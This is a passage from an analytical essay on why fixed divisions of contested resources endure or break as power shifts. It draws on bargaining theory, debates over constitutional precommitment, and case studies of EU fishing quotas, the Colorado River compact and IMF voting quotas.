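This is encouraging evidence that people adjust their shares in roughly this way without a court to enforce them. It is weaker evidence about how large the shares will be, because the researchers chose the values for patience, risk aversion and penalties that best fitted the data. They also cite other research on India and Pakistan, which found that altruism helped sustain such arrangements. Villagers may feel more altruism towards their neighbours than A feels towards B.

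### When a constant division can last

If power keeps changing, a 60:40 split might break down every few years, or it might settle into a permanent division. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, studies two parties who share a constant total, but the portion each starts with varies randomly from year to year. Both dislike risk, so a constant division would be best if they could commit to one.

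Suppose a coin toss decides each year which state controls the sluices and could take all the water. If either state took it all, cooperation would end, and from then on whichever state had control that year would take everything. The value of a share is again its square root, but the whole reservoir is now worth 1.

In Kocherlakota's numerical example, the parties value each year only half as much as the one before. Even equal shares fail, because keeping to 50:50 is worth 1.41 in total, while taking all the water is worth 1.5: 1 now and 0.5 in expected later gains. Equal shares last if the parties value each year at least about 0.59 times as much as the one before. A 60:40 split requires about 0.74, because B gets less from keeping to it.

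Kocherlakota proves that if any constant division can last between two such evenly matched parties, an equal one can. When a constant division can last, every efficient agreement eventually settles at one, whatever its starting shares. Otherwise, the shares keep changing forever. The published version, *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment* (1996), likewise concludes that perfect sharing prevails in the long run only if the parties are patient enough.

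A patient B is more likely to start a preventive war when power shifts permanently, because it cares more about the many years in which it will be weak. If control keeps changing hands, though, a patient state is more willing to leave the other its share, since it will soon need the same restraint in return.

In *Power fluctuations and political economy*, Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011) study a society in which the group in power decides how to divide what everyone produces. They prove that constant divisions are harder to sustain when groups tend to stay in power for longer. A group that seizes everything today has less to fear if it will probably still be in power tomorrow. One might instead expect a secure ruler to behave better, because it has more to gain from future cooperation.

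The next table applies this to the reservoir. The state that controls the sluices may now keep control for many years, and both states value each year at 95 per cent of the one before.

| Chance of keeping control each year | Average time in control | Smallest constant share that a state in control would accept | Which constant divisions last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 28 | 60:40 and 50:50 |
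| 90% | 10 years | 37 | 60:40 and 50:50 |
| 95% | 20 years | 45 | 50:50 but not 60:40 |
| 98% | 50 years | 61 | None |

In the third row, the least-change rule keeps the shares at 60:40 until B first takes control. B's share then rises from 40 to about 45 and never has to change again. In the last row, the state in control gets about 74 units, so the shares switch each time control changes hands.

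Acemoglu and colleagues also find that an agreement on the verge of breaking can be wasteful even if nobody breaks it. The best arrangement then discourages the groups out of power from producing as much, so the ruling group has less to seize. A and B might similarly leave a canal unfinished because finishing it would make the reservoir too tempting to seize.

These results suggest that a fixed 60:40 division is less likely to hold, because B mainly worries that A will become stronger and stay stronger. Fixed shares are more likely to hold when each state expects to be the weaker one at some point.

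Making power harder to use does not always help. According to *The dynamics of political compromise*, constitutional supermajority rules can reduce compromise. A likely reason is that such rules also protect a party that has broken the agreement. If party A knows that party B could never take much from it, A has less to lose by treating B badly now.

With more than two parties, several might leave together. If five of the nine provinces can form their own water union and go on helping each other in dry years, they have much less to lose by leaving than a province that would be on its own. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, points out that earlier models left out this possibility, and shows that it changes the best agreement. A division may therefore have to satisfy every group that could manage alone, as well as each individual province.

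### Uncertain strength and unknown costs

To apply the least-change rule, A and B need to know roughly how strong each of them is. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.80 chance of winning a war, while B puts A's chance at 0.55. A wants at least 70 units, and B will concede at most 65. No division satisfies both, because their estimates differ by more than their combined costs of 0.20.

They could try to compare evidence, but A has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and B knows this. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining its plans would have made them less likely to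 work.

An advantage of fixed shares is that while 60:40 is well inside the range, nobody has to decide whether p is 0.60 or 0.65, and A gains nothing by staging military exercises to impress B. Near the edge, if B gives in to every claim that A has become stronger, A will make more of them, but if B rejects a true one, the result may be war.

However, better information wouldn't always prevent a war. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and by then both sides usually understood each other well. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. *War Is in the Error Term* adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so predicting a particular war is rather like predicting a coin toss. The range is therefore more useful for judging how much risk a division can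 withstand than for predicting when it will fail.

A may also misjudge how much a war would cost B. Suppose p is 0.60 and A can take water without attacking, as in Fearon's model. A thinks that B's costs could be anything from 0 to 20 units, with every amount equally likely. If A takes 65 units, B will fight only if a war would cost it less than 5, so A sees a 25 per cent risk of war. A's expected result is

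0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 50 = 61.25.

That is better for A than keeping 60, and no other amount would do better. A therefore accepts a one-in-four chance of war for an expected gain of little more than one unit. If the old division stayed in force whenever B refused, A would have to start the war itself, and uncertainty about B's costs would no longer give it a reason to try.

### What widens or narrows the range

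Dislike of risk makes fixed shares more durable, because war is a gamble. Suppose fighting costs nothing, but the value of a share is again its square root. A would rather have 60 units for certain than fight for all 100, unless its chance of winning is above 0.77. B would rather keep 40 units than fight, unless A's chance is below 0.37. So the 60:40 split survives a wider range of p than it did when fighting had costs of 0.10 and the states were indifferent to risk.

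Leaders may prefer to gamble on war even if their country as a whole loses by fighting. Powell describes a government that is more likely to stay in office if it wins a war. It may prefer a large part of what is left after a victory to a small part of what the country would have had in peacetime.

An advantage from attacking first also narrows the range. Suppose A would win with a probability of 0.70 if it attacked first but only 0.50 if B did. With costs of 0.10 each, A will wait only if it has at least 60 units, and B will wait only if A has no more than 60. Only a 60:40 division can last, and even a slight change in power would end it. Fearon doubts that this advantage is often large enough to rule out every peaceful division, but thinks it can make other causes of war more dangerous.

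Keeping the peace may be expensive too. Suppose each state has to spend 5 units a year on its army to deter the other, and victory would end that spending. A then keeps 55 units a year in peacetime, which it compares with what it could expect from fighting. The 60:40 division now survives only if p is between 0.55 and 0.65. If each state had to spend more than 10 units a year, no division would be safe. Powell argues that states may therefore go to war to escape the long-term cost of deterring each other.

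### Shares that make a party stronger

The least-change rule may not stop at 70 units if the water makes A stronger. A could use it to grow food for a larger army or to run arms factories. Suppose each extra unit raises A's chance of winning by half a percentage point. When that chance reaches 0.80, A's share rises from 60 to 70. The extra ten units raise A's chance to 0.85, so A's share has to rise to 75, which makes A stronger again. The process ends when A has 80 units and a 0.90 chance of winning. If each extra unit raised A's chance by a full percentage point, the process would end only when A had all the water.

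According to Powell, Fearon later proved that B never fights, despite losing so much, if A's power changes smoothly with its share. A can make a long series of demands, each just small enough for B to accept. Fixed shares can thus fail without war, through concessions that B would have refused if A had asked for them all at once.

A concession is more likely to cause a war if it suddenly makes A much stronger, as control of a mountain pass might. A cannot credibly promise not to use its new advantage, so B may fight over something that has little value in itself. Fearon suggests that this contributed to the Winter War of 1939. Stalin seems to have considered some tiny Finnish islands necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to give them to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to demand more.

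The size of the advantage needed depends on how destructive a war would be. Powell calculates that if war would destroy a fifth of what the states are fighting over, the concession would have to raise A's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain, even if the states were very patient. Most small concessions would fall well short of that.

States can sometimes separate a resource from the power it brings. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength, since this can remove its rival's reason to attack. In the European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make gains too. Similarly, A could take 70 units of water but let B's soldiers guard the dam. B would then have less reason to fear that A would use its larger share to demand more.

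## Legitimacy and the right to bind those who come later

The range of divisions that neither state would fight over depends on each state's costs of war, which depend partly on what its people think of the division. If A's soldiers and engineers regard 60:40 as rightful and would be reluctant to help overturn it, A's costs might rise from 0.10 of the reservoir to 0.15. A would then keep to 60:40 until its chance of winning passed 0.75 instead of 0.70. If they think B cheated them and are keen to fight, A's costs might fall to 0.05 and the threshold to 0.65.

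*Legitimacy* is people's acceptance of an arrangement as rightful, so that they comply without anyone forcing or paying them. A division can match the parties' power and still lack legitimacy. If A grows stronger and makes B accept 70:30, the shares fit their strength better than before, but B's farmers may resent the new split and take water at night. A division can also be legitimate without matching power. Rich people in democracies mostly accept having one vote each, although they have more power than poor people in most other ways.

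People can also accept a division as legitimate without thinking it's the fairest one. B's farmers might prefer 45:55 and still feel bound by 60:40 because their government agreed to it. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010).

The sociologist Max Weber equated legitimacy with people's belief in it. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, objects that this gives social scientists no good way to explain why people stop believing. Beetham argues that power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, the strong and the weak share beliefs that can justify those rules, and the weak have shown their consent, for example by signing an agreement or voting.

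Beetham's example is the British electoral system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins its seat. He argued that the system was losing legitimacy although voters' beliefs had not changed. They still thought that elections should represent them, but parties' shares of seats had moved further from their shares of votes. The loss began before people publicly acknowledged it. A fixed share of water can lose its justification in the same way, while both states keep to it and nobody changes their mind about what is fair.

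### What acceptance rests on

People may accept a fixed division because they consented to it, think it fair, find that it works well, or are used to it. A growing gap between shares and power affects each of these reasons differently.

A's new army affects consent least, because B still signed the treaty. Beetham argues that acts such as signing create an obligation whatever the motive, so B's signature would count even if B signed only because A had better wells. But the people who signed eventually die, and their successors may never have agreed to it.

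Whether drift makes a division less fair depends on why people thought it fair. A division based on population loses its justification when the populations change, but not when only A's army grows. Equal votes can survive enormous changes in wealth because the case for them never depended on wealth.

The philosophers David Hume and Jeremy Bentham justified political authority by its good consequences. A division that keeps the peace and gets canals built can win acceptance for the same reason, but drift undermines that justification once both states start preparing for war, or once B has water to spare while A's towns go short.

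The habit of accepting a fixed division usually grows stronger with time, even as power shifts. Those shifts threaten the habit indirectly, when the gap between shares and power becomes so obvious that people ask for a reason and are told only that things have always been this way. A division supported only by habit may therefore last for decades and then lose acceptance quickly.

### The hill villages and the hill estates

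Whether people ought to accept an inherited division is a moral question, separate from whether they do accept it, which depends on their beliefs. Even a simple example shows how hard the moral question is. Suppose a country has one reservoir, and its constitution reserves 40 of the reservoir's 100 units for the people of the hills and 60 for those of the lowlands. At the founding there were 40,000 hill people and 60,000 lowlanders. A century later the hill people are a fifth of the population, but they still have their 40 units. The table gives two ways this could have happened.

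| | Hill villages | Hill estates |
|---|---|---|
| Hill population now | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Lowland population now | 160,000 | 60,000 |
| Who the hill people are | Poor farmers with no other water | Heirs of the landowners who wrote the constitution |
| What they do with their 40 units | Water their crops | Fill ornamental lakes and sell the rest |

In both versions, a hill resident has about 2.7 times as much water as a lowlander. A rule based only on shares and populations therefore could not distinguish the villages' share, which protects a small group from a growing majority, from the estates' share, which protects the privilege of a shrinking group.

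### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson would have let both shares expire. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that no generation may bind the next, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce but cannot burden their successors. He reasoned that if a man had a natural right to pledge his land for his debts, he could consume its produce for several generations to come, and the land would belong to the dead.

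Jefferson thought that a generation, like an individual, has no natural right to bind its successors to pay its debts. A society's laws can require an heir to pay a dead man's debts, but he argued that no such law governs successive generations, which are like independent nations. If the French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the entire rent of France, he held, the living French would not have to give up the country to the Genoese.

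To work out how long a law may last, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. They could bind themselves for 34 years at the start, but for only one year at the age of 54. Real generations overlap, so he used mortality tables to calculate when half the adults alive at any moment would be dead. He got 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after that time, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

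This would end the estates' privilege, as Jefferson surely intended. His list of things the principle calls into question includes hereditary offices, privileges attached to land and perpetual monopolies. But the villages' share would also lapse, at a time when the lowlanders outnumber the villagers four to one and want the water for new towns. The argument does not guarantee the villages a place in the next constitution.

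James Madison, who had helped write the American constitution, replied in February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He welcomed the principle as a curb on unjust burdens but expected trouble from fixed expiry dates. A government that came up for revision so often would lose the respect that age brings, and each revision might create new factions. If property rights lapsed, people would fight over whether to revive them, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

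Madison also gave the estates their best argument. He wrote that the living have a claim to the earth only in its natural state, and that they owe something for improvements the dead have made. If the owners' ancestors built the dam on condition that their heirs would receive 40 units, the lowlanders are benefiting from that bargain. But Madison added that the living must not owe more than the dead advanced. Suppose the dam was worth 600 units to the lowlanders, and the owners now draw 20 units a year more than their numbers would give them. Ignoring interest, the lowlanders will have given up the dam's full value after 30 years, but under a fixed share they would keep losing 20 units a year.

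Madison's most searching objection was to Jefferson's assumption that a majority could bind everyone for 19 years. He argued that majorities have no such right by nature, because people must first have agreed unanimously to follow the majority, and those born later never took part in that agreement. Unless their silence can count as agreement, even this year's laws do not bind them. Madison therefore inferred assent wherever nobody expressly dissents. That would support either hill share while the lowlanders were content with it, but not once they had begun to campaign against it.

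### Ulysses and the people tied to the mast

Much of the modern dispute centers on a story from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster used the story to explain how people who know their will is weak can still act rationally. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) recounts Elster's suggestion that a constitution might similarly be a way for the electorate to protect itself "against its own impulsiveness".

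The comparison suits the villages' share fairly well if the lowlanders, already the majority at the founding, gave up the power to take all the water because they expected to be tempted. It does not suit the estates at all, because there the landowners tied the lowlanders, rather than themselves, to the mast. Elster had already noticed in 1979 that each generation wants to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors. He concluded that later generations have no duty to feel bound and no right to bind anyone else.

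Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, defended constitutional constraints without assuming that people are weak-willed. As Kis (2009) explains the argument in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, people cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, and they will never get to the matter itself if the procedure is always open to dispute. Constitution-makers therefore help later generations by making the procedure hard to change. Holmes compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which let people take part in a conversation.

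This is a good reply to Jefferson, because a generation that inherited no procedure would first have to fight over how to vote. But it supports fixed procedures much more than fixed results. The hill people and the lowlanders need to know how many votes each side has before they can decide where to build a road, but they can make that decision whether the hills get 40 units of water or 20. If they argued about water at every session, they might get little else done. That is a reason to reopen the shares rarely, but not to fix them for good. If the constitution fixed the hill people's votes, Holmes's argument would apply equally to the villages and the estates, since the procedure would be stable in both cases.

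The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejected the comparison with Ulysses in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). In its chapter *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, he calls taking part in making laws "the right of rights" and says that recognising someone's rights shows confidence in their ability to think responsibly about other people's interests. Kis explains what this implies for constitutions. Ulysses knows that the song will cloud his judgment, but citizens who reject their founders' view have usually not lost their reason, because people continue to disagree about justice in good faith for generations. The founding majority's opinion is therefore no more the community's real opinion than a later majority's. Panics do happen, but they pass, so a compulsory delay before the vote would deal with them.

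*Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is fairly clear in Homer, but a crew would have no way to tell which of two sober majorities, a century apart, to trust.

Waldron's other objection is that the crew follow an exact order, whereas judges must interpret abstract principles and so use their own judgment. This objection is strong against a right to free speech but very weak against fixed shares, because "40 units" is about as exact as an order can be. His point about disagreement is much more damaging. Lowlanders who think every person should have the same amount of water are not under a spell, and the estates' owners have no good reason to treat them as if they were.

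The same is true of lowlanders who want the villages' water, but here they would be judging a dispute in which they stand to gain. Waldron rejects the assumption that majorities are predatory and prefers to assume that citizens care about justice, but even honest lowlanders might underestimate how much water hill crops need. Marmor (2007), in *Are Constitutions Legitimate?*, argues that majority voting also treats everybody's view equally. That is little comfort to a villager whom four lowlanders outvote every year. Kis also points out that Waldron's objections would count against elected parliaments, which Waldron defends, because members of parliament are a small minority of the citizens and they too use their own judgment.

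Elster withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). According to Rothwell, he conceded that constitutions "may bind others" and may not have the power to bind at all, since almost nothing outside a society can enforce its commitments as the ropes held Ulysses. He also argued that a person has a part that plans ahead and can restrain the rest, while no group in society has a special claim to represent the general interest. Some philosophers reply that a people is one agent that lives through many generations, so its past commitments are its own. That is hard to apply to a division of water, where one part of the people gains what another loses.

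If the founders have no special authority, the villages and the estates need another reason to keep their water. Marmor distinguishes rules about how government works, where having a settled answer often matters more than having the best one, from basic rights, where stability matters little and people should have the rights they ought to have. Shares of water can resemble either. If the villages could manage equally well with 40 units or 38, the country should probably leave the number alone and avoid the argument. If they would lose their crops with 20, they have a reason to keep 40 that does not depend on the constitution's age. The lowlanders could accept that reason without changing their beliefs about fairness, as Beetham's account requires.

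The estates have no such reason once the lowlanders have paid for the dam. Their owners need a fixed share because they would lose a fair argument about it, while the villages need one because they might be outvoted even if they won the argument. But the villages' case could also weaken if the lowland towns grew so much that people there ran short of drinking water.

### Why the favoured party can usually block a change

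Each hill group may be able to keep its share even if its case is weak. A party that bargains for a fixed share will normally ask for a veto as well, because a share that the other side can vote away is not fixed. Founders therefore tend to let the people who would lose from a change block it.

A fixed share of votes can amount to a veto. Suppose parliament has 100 seats, the constitution guarantees the hill people 40 of them, and amendments need 67 votes. The lowlanders have 60 seats, so they need seven hill members to vote with them, however small the hill population becomes. If seats followed population and the hill people were now a fifth of it, they would have only 20 seats and could not stop an amendment. The lowlanders could try to lower the threshold first, but that normally takes 67 votes too.

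The favoured party also tends to care more. If an amendment moved 20 units from the hills to the lowlands, each hill resident would lose four times as much as each lowlander gained. Estate owners would have good reason to attend meetings and pay for campaigns, while many lowlanders would hardly notice their gain.

Jefferson foresaw this difficulty. He rejected the argument that a generation free to repeal old laws is as free as one whose laws expire, writing that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent" because representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, bribery corrupts them and private interests lead their members astray. Under a permanent law, the estates only have to keep their opponents from reaching 67 votes. If the law lapsed after 19 years, the estates would need a majority to renew it. But so would the villages, who would probably fail to get one.

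One of Holmes's opening questions is why a minority should be able to block amendments. The villages are a good reason to allow it, but the estates could use the same veto just as easily. An amendment rule could give a veto only to groups that would suffer serious hardship, but then someone would have to decide what counts as hardship, and the lowlanders and the hill people would fight over who that should be.

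The lowlanders could pay the estates to give up their share, though the owners could hold out for nearly everything the water is worth to the lowlanders. The lowlanders could also ignore the veto. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why the powerful would ever defer to constitutional rules that stand in their way, and the lowlanders, with four fifths of the population, might well ask the same. Overriding the estates would replace a division they could no longer justify with a more justifiable one, but it would be unlawful. Other minorities with guarantees in the same constitution, including some with much better claims, would then have reason to doubt their own.

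## Fixed shares in practice

Governments have used fixed shares for decades in European fisheries, on the Colorado River and at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. In all three, parties that benefited from the original division could block a new one, even as fish, water and wealth moved elsewhere. The fishing shares have mostly held, though Britain gained a larger part of the catch when it left the European Union. The Colorado no longer carries enough water to supply the shares the states agreed on. The IMF's shares have changed several times, but much more slowly than the world economy.

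### European fishing quotas

Every year, ministers from the European Union's member states set a *total allowable catch* for each stock of fish, such as cod in the North Sea. Since 1983 they have divided each limit among the member states in fixed percentages, under a principle called *relative stability*. The percentages differ between stocks, so a country may get most of the sole in one sea but little of the cod in another.

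The European Commission (1980) based each country's share on its average catches between 1973 and 1978. It left out 1978 catches above the quotas it had proposed, so no country gained by overfishing that year. Governments also made allowances for regions that lived on fishing, and for countries whose boats had lost distant fishing grounds when Iceland, Norway and others claimed the seas within 200 miles of their coasts.

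When shares are based on past catches, somebody has to choose which years count. For North Sea herring, the usual period made little sense, because the stock was collapsing until 1976 and the fishery then closed for two years. The European Commission (1983) listed six other suggestions, including 1950–1969, 1967–1976 and the ten years in which each country had its highest catches. The whole settlement took about six years to negotiate. From Fearon's argument about holding out, we would expect long negotiations when the shares are going to last.

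The fixed percentages spared ministers a great deal of work. In January 1990 a British minister told Parliament that they had hardly changed since 1983 (Hansard, 1990). The exceptions were small adjustments when Spain and Portugal joined and an allowance called the Hague preference. Ministers had to set 102 catch limits each year, and without fixed shares they could also have had to argue over how to divide each one.

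The Hague preference can change the percentages for certain stocks when the catch limit falls below a set level, as a later answer in Hansard (1998) explains. It favours Ireland and parts of Britain. Relative stability is therefore a fixed division with a small exception governed by rules. Governments may also swap quotas, so the country given the right to fish by the percentages is not always the one that catches the fish.

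Ministers went on fighting over the size of the limits. A country with 10 per cent of a stock gets 1,000 tonnes more this year if it persuades the others to raise the limit by 10,000 tonnes. A secure share should also make it careful, because it will bear a tenth of the loss if the stock shrinks. Evidently this was not enough to make countries patient, since ministers with angry fleets at home often set limits above what scientists advised, and governments enforced them poorly.

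As the North Sea warmed, hake spread into it in large numbers, but countries whose boats had caught few hake there in the 1970s had little quota for it. In *The Common Fisheries Policy*, Sobrino and Sobrido describe a 2013 reform that kept relative stability and also banned boats from throwing unwanted catches back into the sea. A crew cannot choose exactly which fish it catches, so under these two rules a boat with plenty of haddock quota and almost no hake quota may have to stop fishing for haddock once it has used up its hake quota.

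Spain joined in 1986 with one of Europe's largest fleets and small quota percentages. Some Spanish owners registered their boats as British and fished against British quotas, which is known as quota-hopping. Morin (2000), in *The fisheries resources in the European Union*, traces it to a conflict between national percentages and the freedom to set up a business in any member state. A 1988 British law restricted registration to boats with mostly British owners, but the European Court of Justice ruled against it in 1991. Britain's percentages did not change, but some of the profit went to Spain.

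British fishermen had a larger complaint. Many of them had fished off Iceland before the 200-mile limits, so the baseline years gave them less credit for the waters around Britain, where French, Dutch and Danish boats had long fished. In the English Channel, Britain got 9 per cent of the cod and France got 84 per cent. Many fishermen thought a country's share should depend on how much of the fish lived in its waters.

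British ministers nonetheless defended the percentages. In December 1989 they regarded Britain's share as favourable and expected almost any revision to reduce it, since Spain was pressing for more. The fishermen and the ministers could both be right, because they were comparing the share with different alternatives. New talks inside the Union would probably have given Britain less fish, while full control of its own waters would have given it more.

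Britain got that control by leaving the Union in 2020, although fishing is a tiny part of its economy and voters had many other reasons to leave. Under the trade agreement of December 2020, the Union gave up a quarter of its catch in British waters, measured by value. More than half of this transfer took effect in 2021 and the rest by 2025, and the new percentages stay constant after that. British fishing leaders had hoped for far more and accused their government of sacrificing them.

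The agreement guaranteed the Union's boats access to British waters only until June 2026. After that, Britain could have made the Union negotiate for access every year. But British boats sell much of their catch in the Union, which could have responded to a refusal with tariffs. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to keep the existing access until June 2038, as part of a wider deal that also committed them to easing trade in food. Britain gave up the yearly bargaining it had won by leaving in exchange for easier food trade, which it wanted more. As of late 2026, the 27 remaining members still divide their own part of the catch under relative stability, and the talks each winter are still mainly about the totals.

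### The Colorado River

About 40 million people in the western United States and Mexico depend on the Colorado River. In 1922 negotiators from seven American states signed a compact that divided the states into an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). Each basin received the use of 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres).

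The compact was a bargain between California, which was growing fastest, and several slower-growing states. Western water law gave priority to whoever used the water first, so the upstream states feared that California would claim the river before they had built anything. They wanted a guaranteed share before that happened, and California needed support in Congress for a large federal dam. The negotiators tried to allot water to each state according to the land it could irrigate, but the claims exceeded the water in the river. They then divided the states into two groups and gave each group half the water, much as Schelling's players fell back on equality when too many standards competed.

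This settlement let Congress approve the future Hoover Dam in 1928 and let the upstream states develop slowly without losing their rights. It prevented less bargaining within each basin, because the states still had to divide their half. Arizona refused to ratify the compact until 1944. In 1934 its governor sent National Guard soldiers to stop work on a dam that would supply California. A lawsuit between the two states lasted from 1952 until 1963, when the Supreme Court upheld 4.4 million acre-feet for California, 2.8 million for Arizona and 0.3 million for Nevada.

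The negotiators of the 1922 Colorado River Compact thought the river carried well over 16 million acre-feet in an average year. They had only a few decades of records, which included some of the wettest years in centuries. A government hydrologist, E. C. La Rue, had produced lower estimates, but the negotiators did not rely on them. The river averaged less than 15 million acre-feet over the following century, and about 12.5 million since 2000. In 1944 the United States also promised Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet a year.

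The states had set the shares as volumes instead of percentages, so the shrinking river also changed the two basins' relative shares. The table shows how much would be left for the Upper Basin if the Lower Basin and Mexico received their full volumes. The last column shows what each basin would get if they divided the water equally after supplying Mexico. All figures are in millions of acre-feet and exclude evaporation and the tributaries that join downstream.

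| River's flow in a year | Lower Basin's fixed volume | Left for the Upper Basin | Each basin's part under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 14.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 12.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

In the last row, a 50:50 division has become 68:32, though the states in neither basin have asked for a new one. The upstream states avoided this problem when they divided their half among themselves in 1948 by using percentages, such as 51.75 per cent for Colorado. They did so because they did not know how much water they would have.

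The states also disagree about who has to bear the shortage. The compact forbids the Upper Basin from *causing* the flow past Lee Ferry to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten-year period. Lower Basin states read this as a duty to deliver that much. Upper Basin states reply that a warming climate is shrinking the river and that they are not causing the decline. So the two sides disagree about what would count as a breach, even though the compact gives an exact number.

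Two huge reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, hid the problem for decades. The Upper Basin never used its full volume, so the Lower Basin could keep using all of its own while the stored water lasted. As the reservoirs fell, the states kept the compact unamended, but they and the federal government added temporary rules in 2007 and 2019. In 2023 the Lower Basin states agreed to leave 3 million acre-feet in the reservoirs by the end of 2026, mostly in return for federal money.

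The 2007 rules expire at the end of 2026, and the states could not agree on new ones. The Lower Basin offered to use less but wanted the Upper Basin to share the deepest cuts. The Upper Basin refused compulsory cuts because many of its farmers have no large reservoir above them and already go short of water when little snow falls. Myskow (2026), in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*, reported that by June 2026, in the river's worst year on record, the talks were deadlocked and the federal government was threatening to impose a plan. The government imposed one in August without a deal among the seven states, according to Winslow (2026), in *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*.

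The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. The department set rules for 2027 and 2028 within a ten-year framework. ABC15 Arizona's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) reports that the state's annual cut will rise by 48 per cent to 760,000 acre-feet. That is about 27 per cent of Arizona's share of 2.8 million acre-feet. Arizona is vulnerable because in 1968 it accepted a lower priority than California's to get federal approval for the canal that supplies Phoenix and Tucson.

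Snider (2026) warned in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with 'draconian' cuts for Arizona* that the plan could set off a legal fight. The volumes set in 1922 are still law in late 2026, but federal officials now have to decide, a few years at a time, how much water the states actually get. The old shares may have made a compromise harder, because each basin can hope that a court will accept its reading of them.

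### Votes at the International Monetary Fund

Each member of the IMF has a *quota*, which determines its contribution and most of its votes, and guides how much it can borrow. The first quotas supposedly came from a formula. *The Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Buira, 2024) quotes Raymond Mikesell, the economist who wrote it. In April 1943 Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury asked Mikesell for a formula based on gold and dollar holdings, national income and trade. White also told him that it had to produce quotas of about $2.9 billion for the United States, half as much for Britain, slightly less for the Soviet Union and somewhat less again for China. Mikesell took some liberties with his estimates to reach those figures. When delegates asked him to explain the quotas, he talked for twenty minutes without revealing the formula.

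The American delegates were franker in private. The Bretton Woods Committee (2024) quotes minutes from the 1944 founding conference in which they discussed giving the Soviet Union a larger quota than it would otherwise deserve, because the Allies needed it to win the war. They also wanted to give China a larger quota than India to keep China happy while they fought Japan. The quotas therefore reflected political power in 1944, and a formula was used to justify them publicly.

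Members review the quotas at least every five years, so these shares have never been fixed permanently. But between reviews, members can approve a loan without renegotiating how many votes each has. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) explains that even in a review, members normally apply the formula only to new quotas and leave the existing ones alone. This makes it easier to raise money, since no country has to give up what it already has, but makes the shares slow to change.

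Buira's figures from the late 1990s show how slow this was. The quotas in the table are in millions of special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account. The last column uses *purchasing power parity*, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

| Country | Quota | Quota per $100 billion of national income, at market exchange rates | Quota per $100 billion, at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
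| Belgium | 4,607 | 1,779 | 1,922 |
| Netherlands | 5,162 | 1,328 | 1,521 |
| Mexico | 2,586 | 679 | 329 |
| Brazil | 3,036 | 401 | 297 |
| China | 4,687 | 505 | 118 |

Relative to the size of its economy, Belgium's quota was either 3.5 or 16 times China's, depending on how economic size is measured. Members who argue about which measure to use are therefore arguing about shares, as principals do when they dispute the scales of their utilities.

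Members have often preferred equality to any formula. In one review, Germany and Japan got the same quota although Japan's economy was twice the size, and France and Britain tied for the next place. Later, after regaining Hong Kong, China asked for a larger quota and received the same one as Canada. Equal rank seems to have been a focal point for countries that would have objected to coming just below a rival.

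In the voting system, a fixed number of votes became a shrinking share of the total. The founders gave each country 250 *basic votes*, plus one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota. A country with a quota of 10 million therefore had 350 votes, 71 per cent of them basic. If all quotas grew tenfold, it would have 1,250 votes, only 20 per cent of them basic. Buira calculates that basic votes fell from 12.4 per cent of the total among the founding countries to 2.1 per cent, even though many more countries had joined. To correct this, members agreed in 2008 to triple the basic votes and then fix them as a percentage of the total. On the Colorado, by contrast, a fixed volume became a growing share because the total shrank.

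The gap between votes and economic size has persisted. Colodenco and colleagues estimate that emerging and developing countries produce 60 per cent of the world's output at purchasing power parity but have 40 per cent of the votes. China produces over 18 per cent but has 6.08 per cent of the votes, slightly fewer than Japan, which produces 3.5 per cent.

Changing the quotas takes 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block any change alone. The threshold used to be 80 per cent, but members raised it in the 1970s as the American share declined, which preserved the veto. If members applied the current formula to all quotas, the United States would fall to 13.99 per cent and China would rise to 13.84, so the United States would have to vote to give up its own veto. Many of the poorest countries would also lose votes, because their economies have grown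 slowly.

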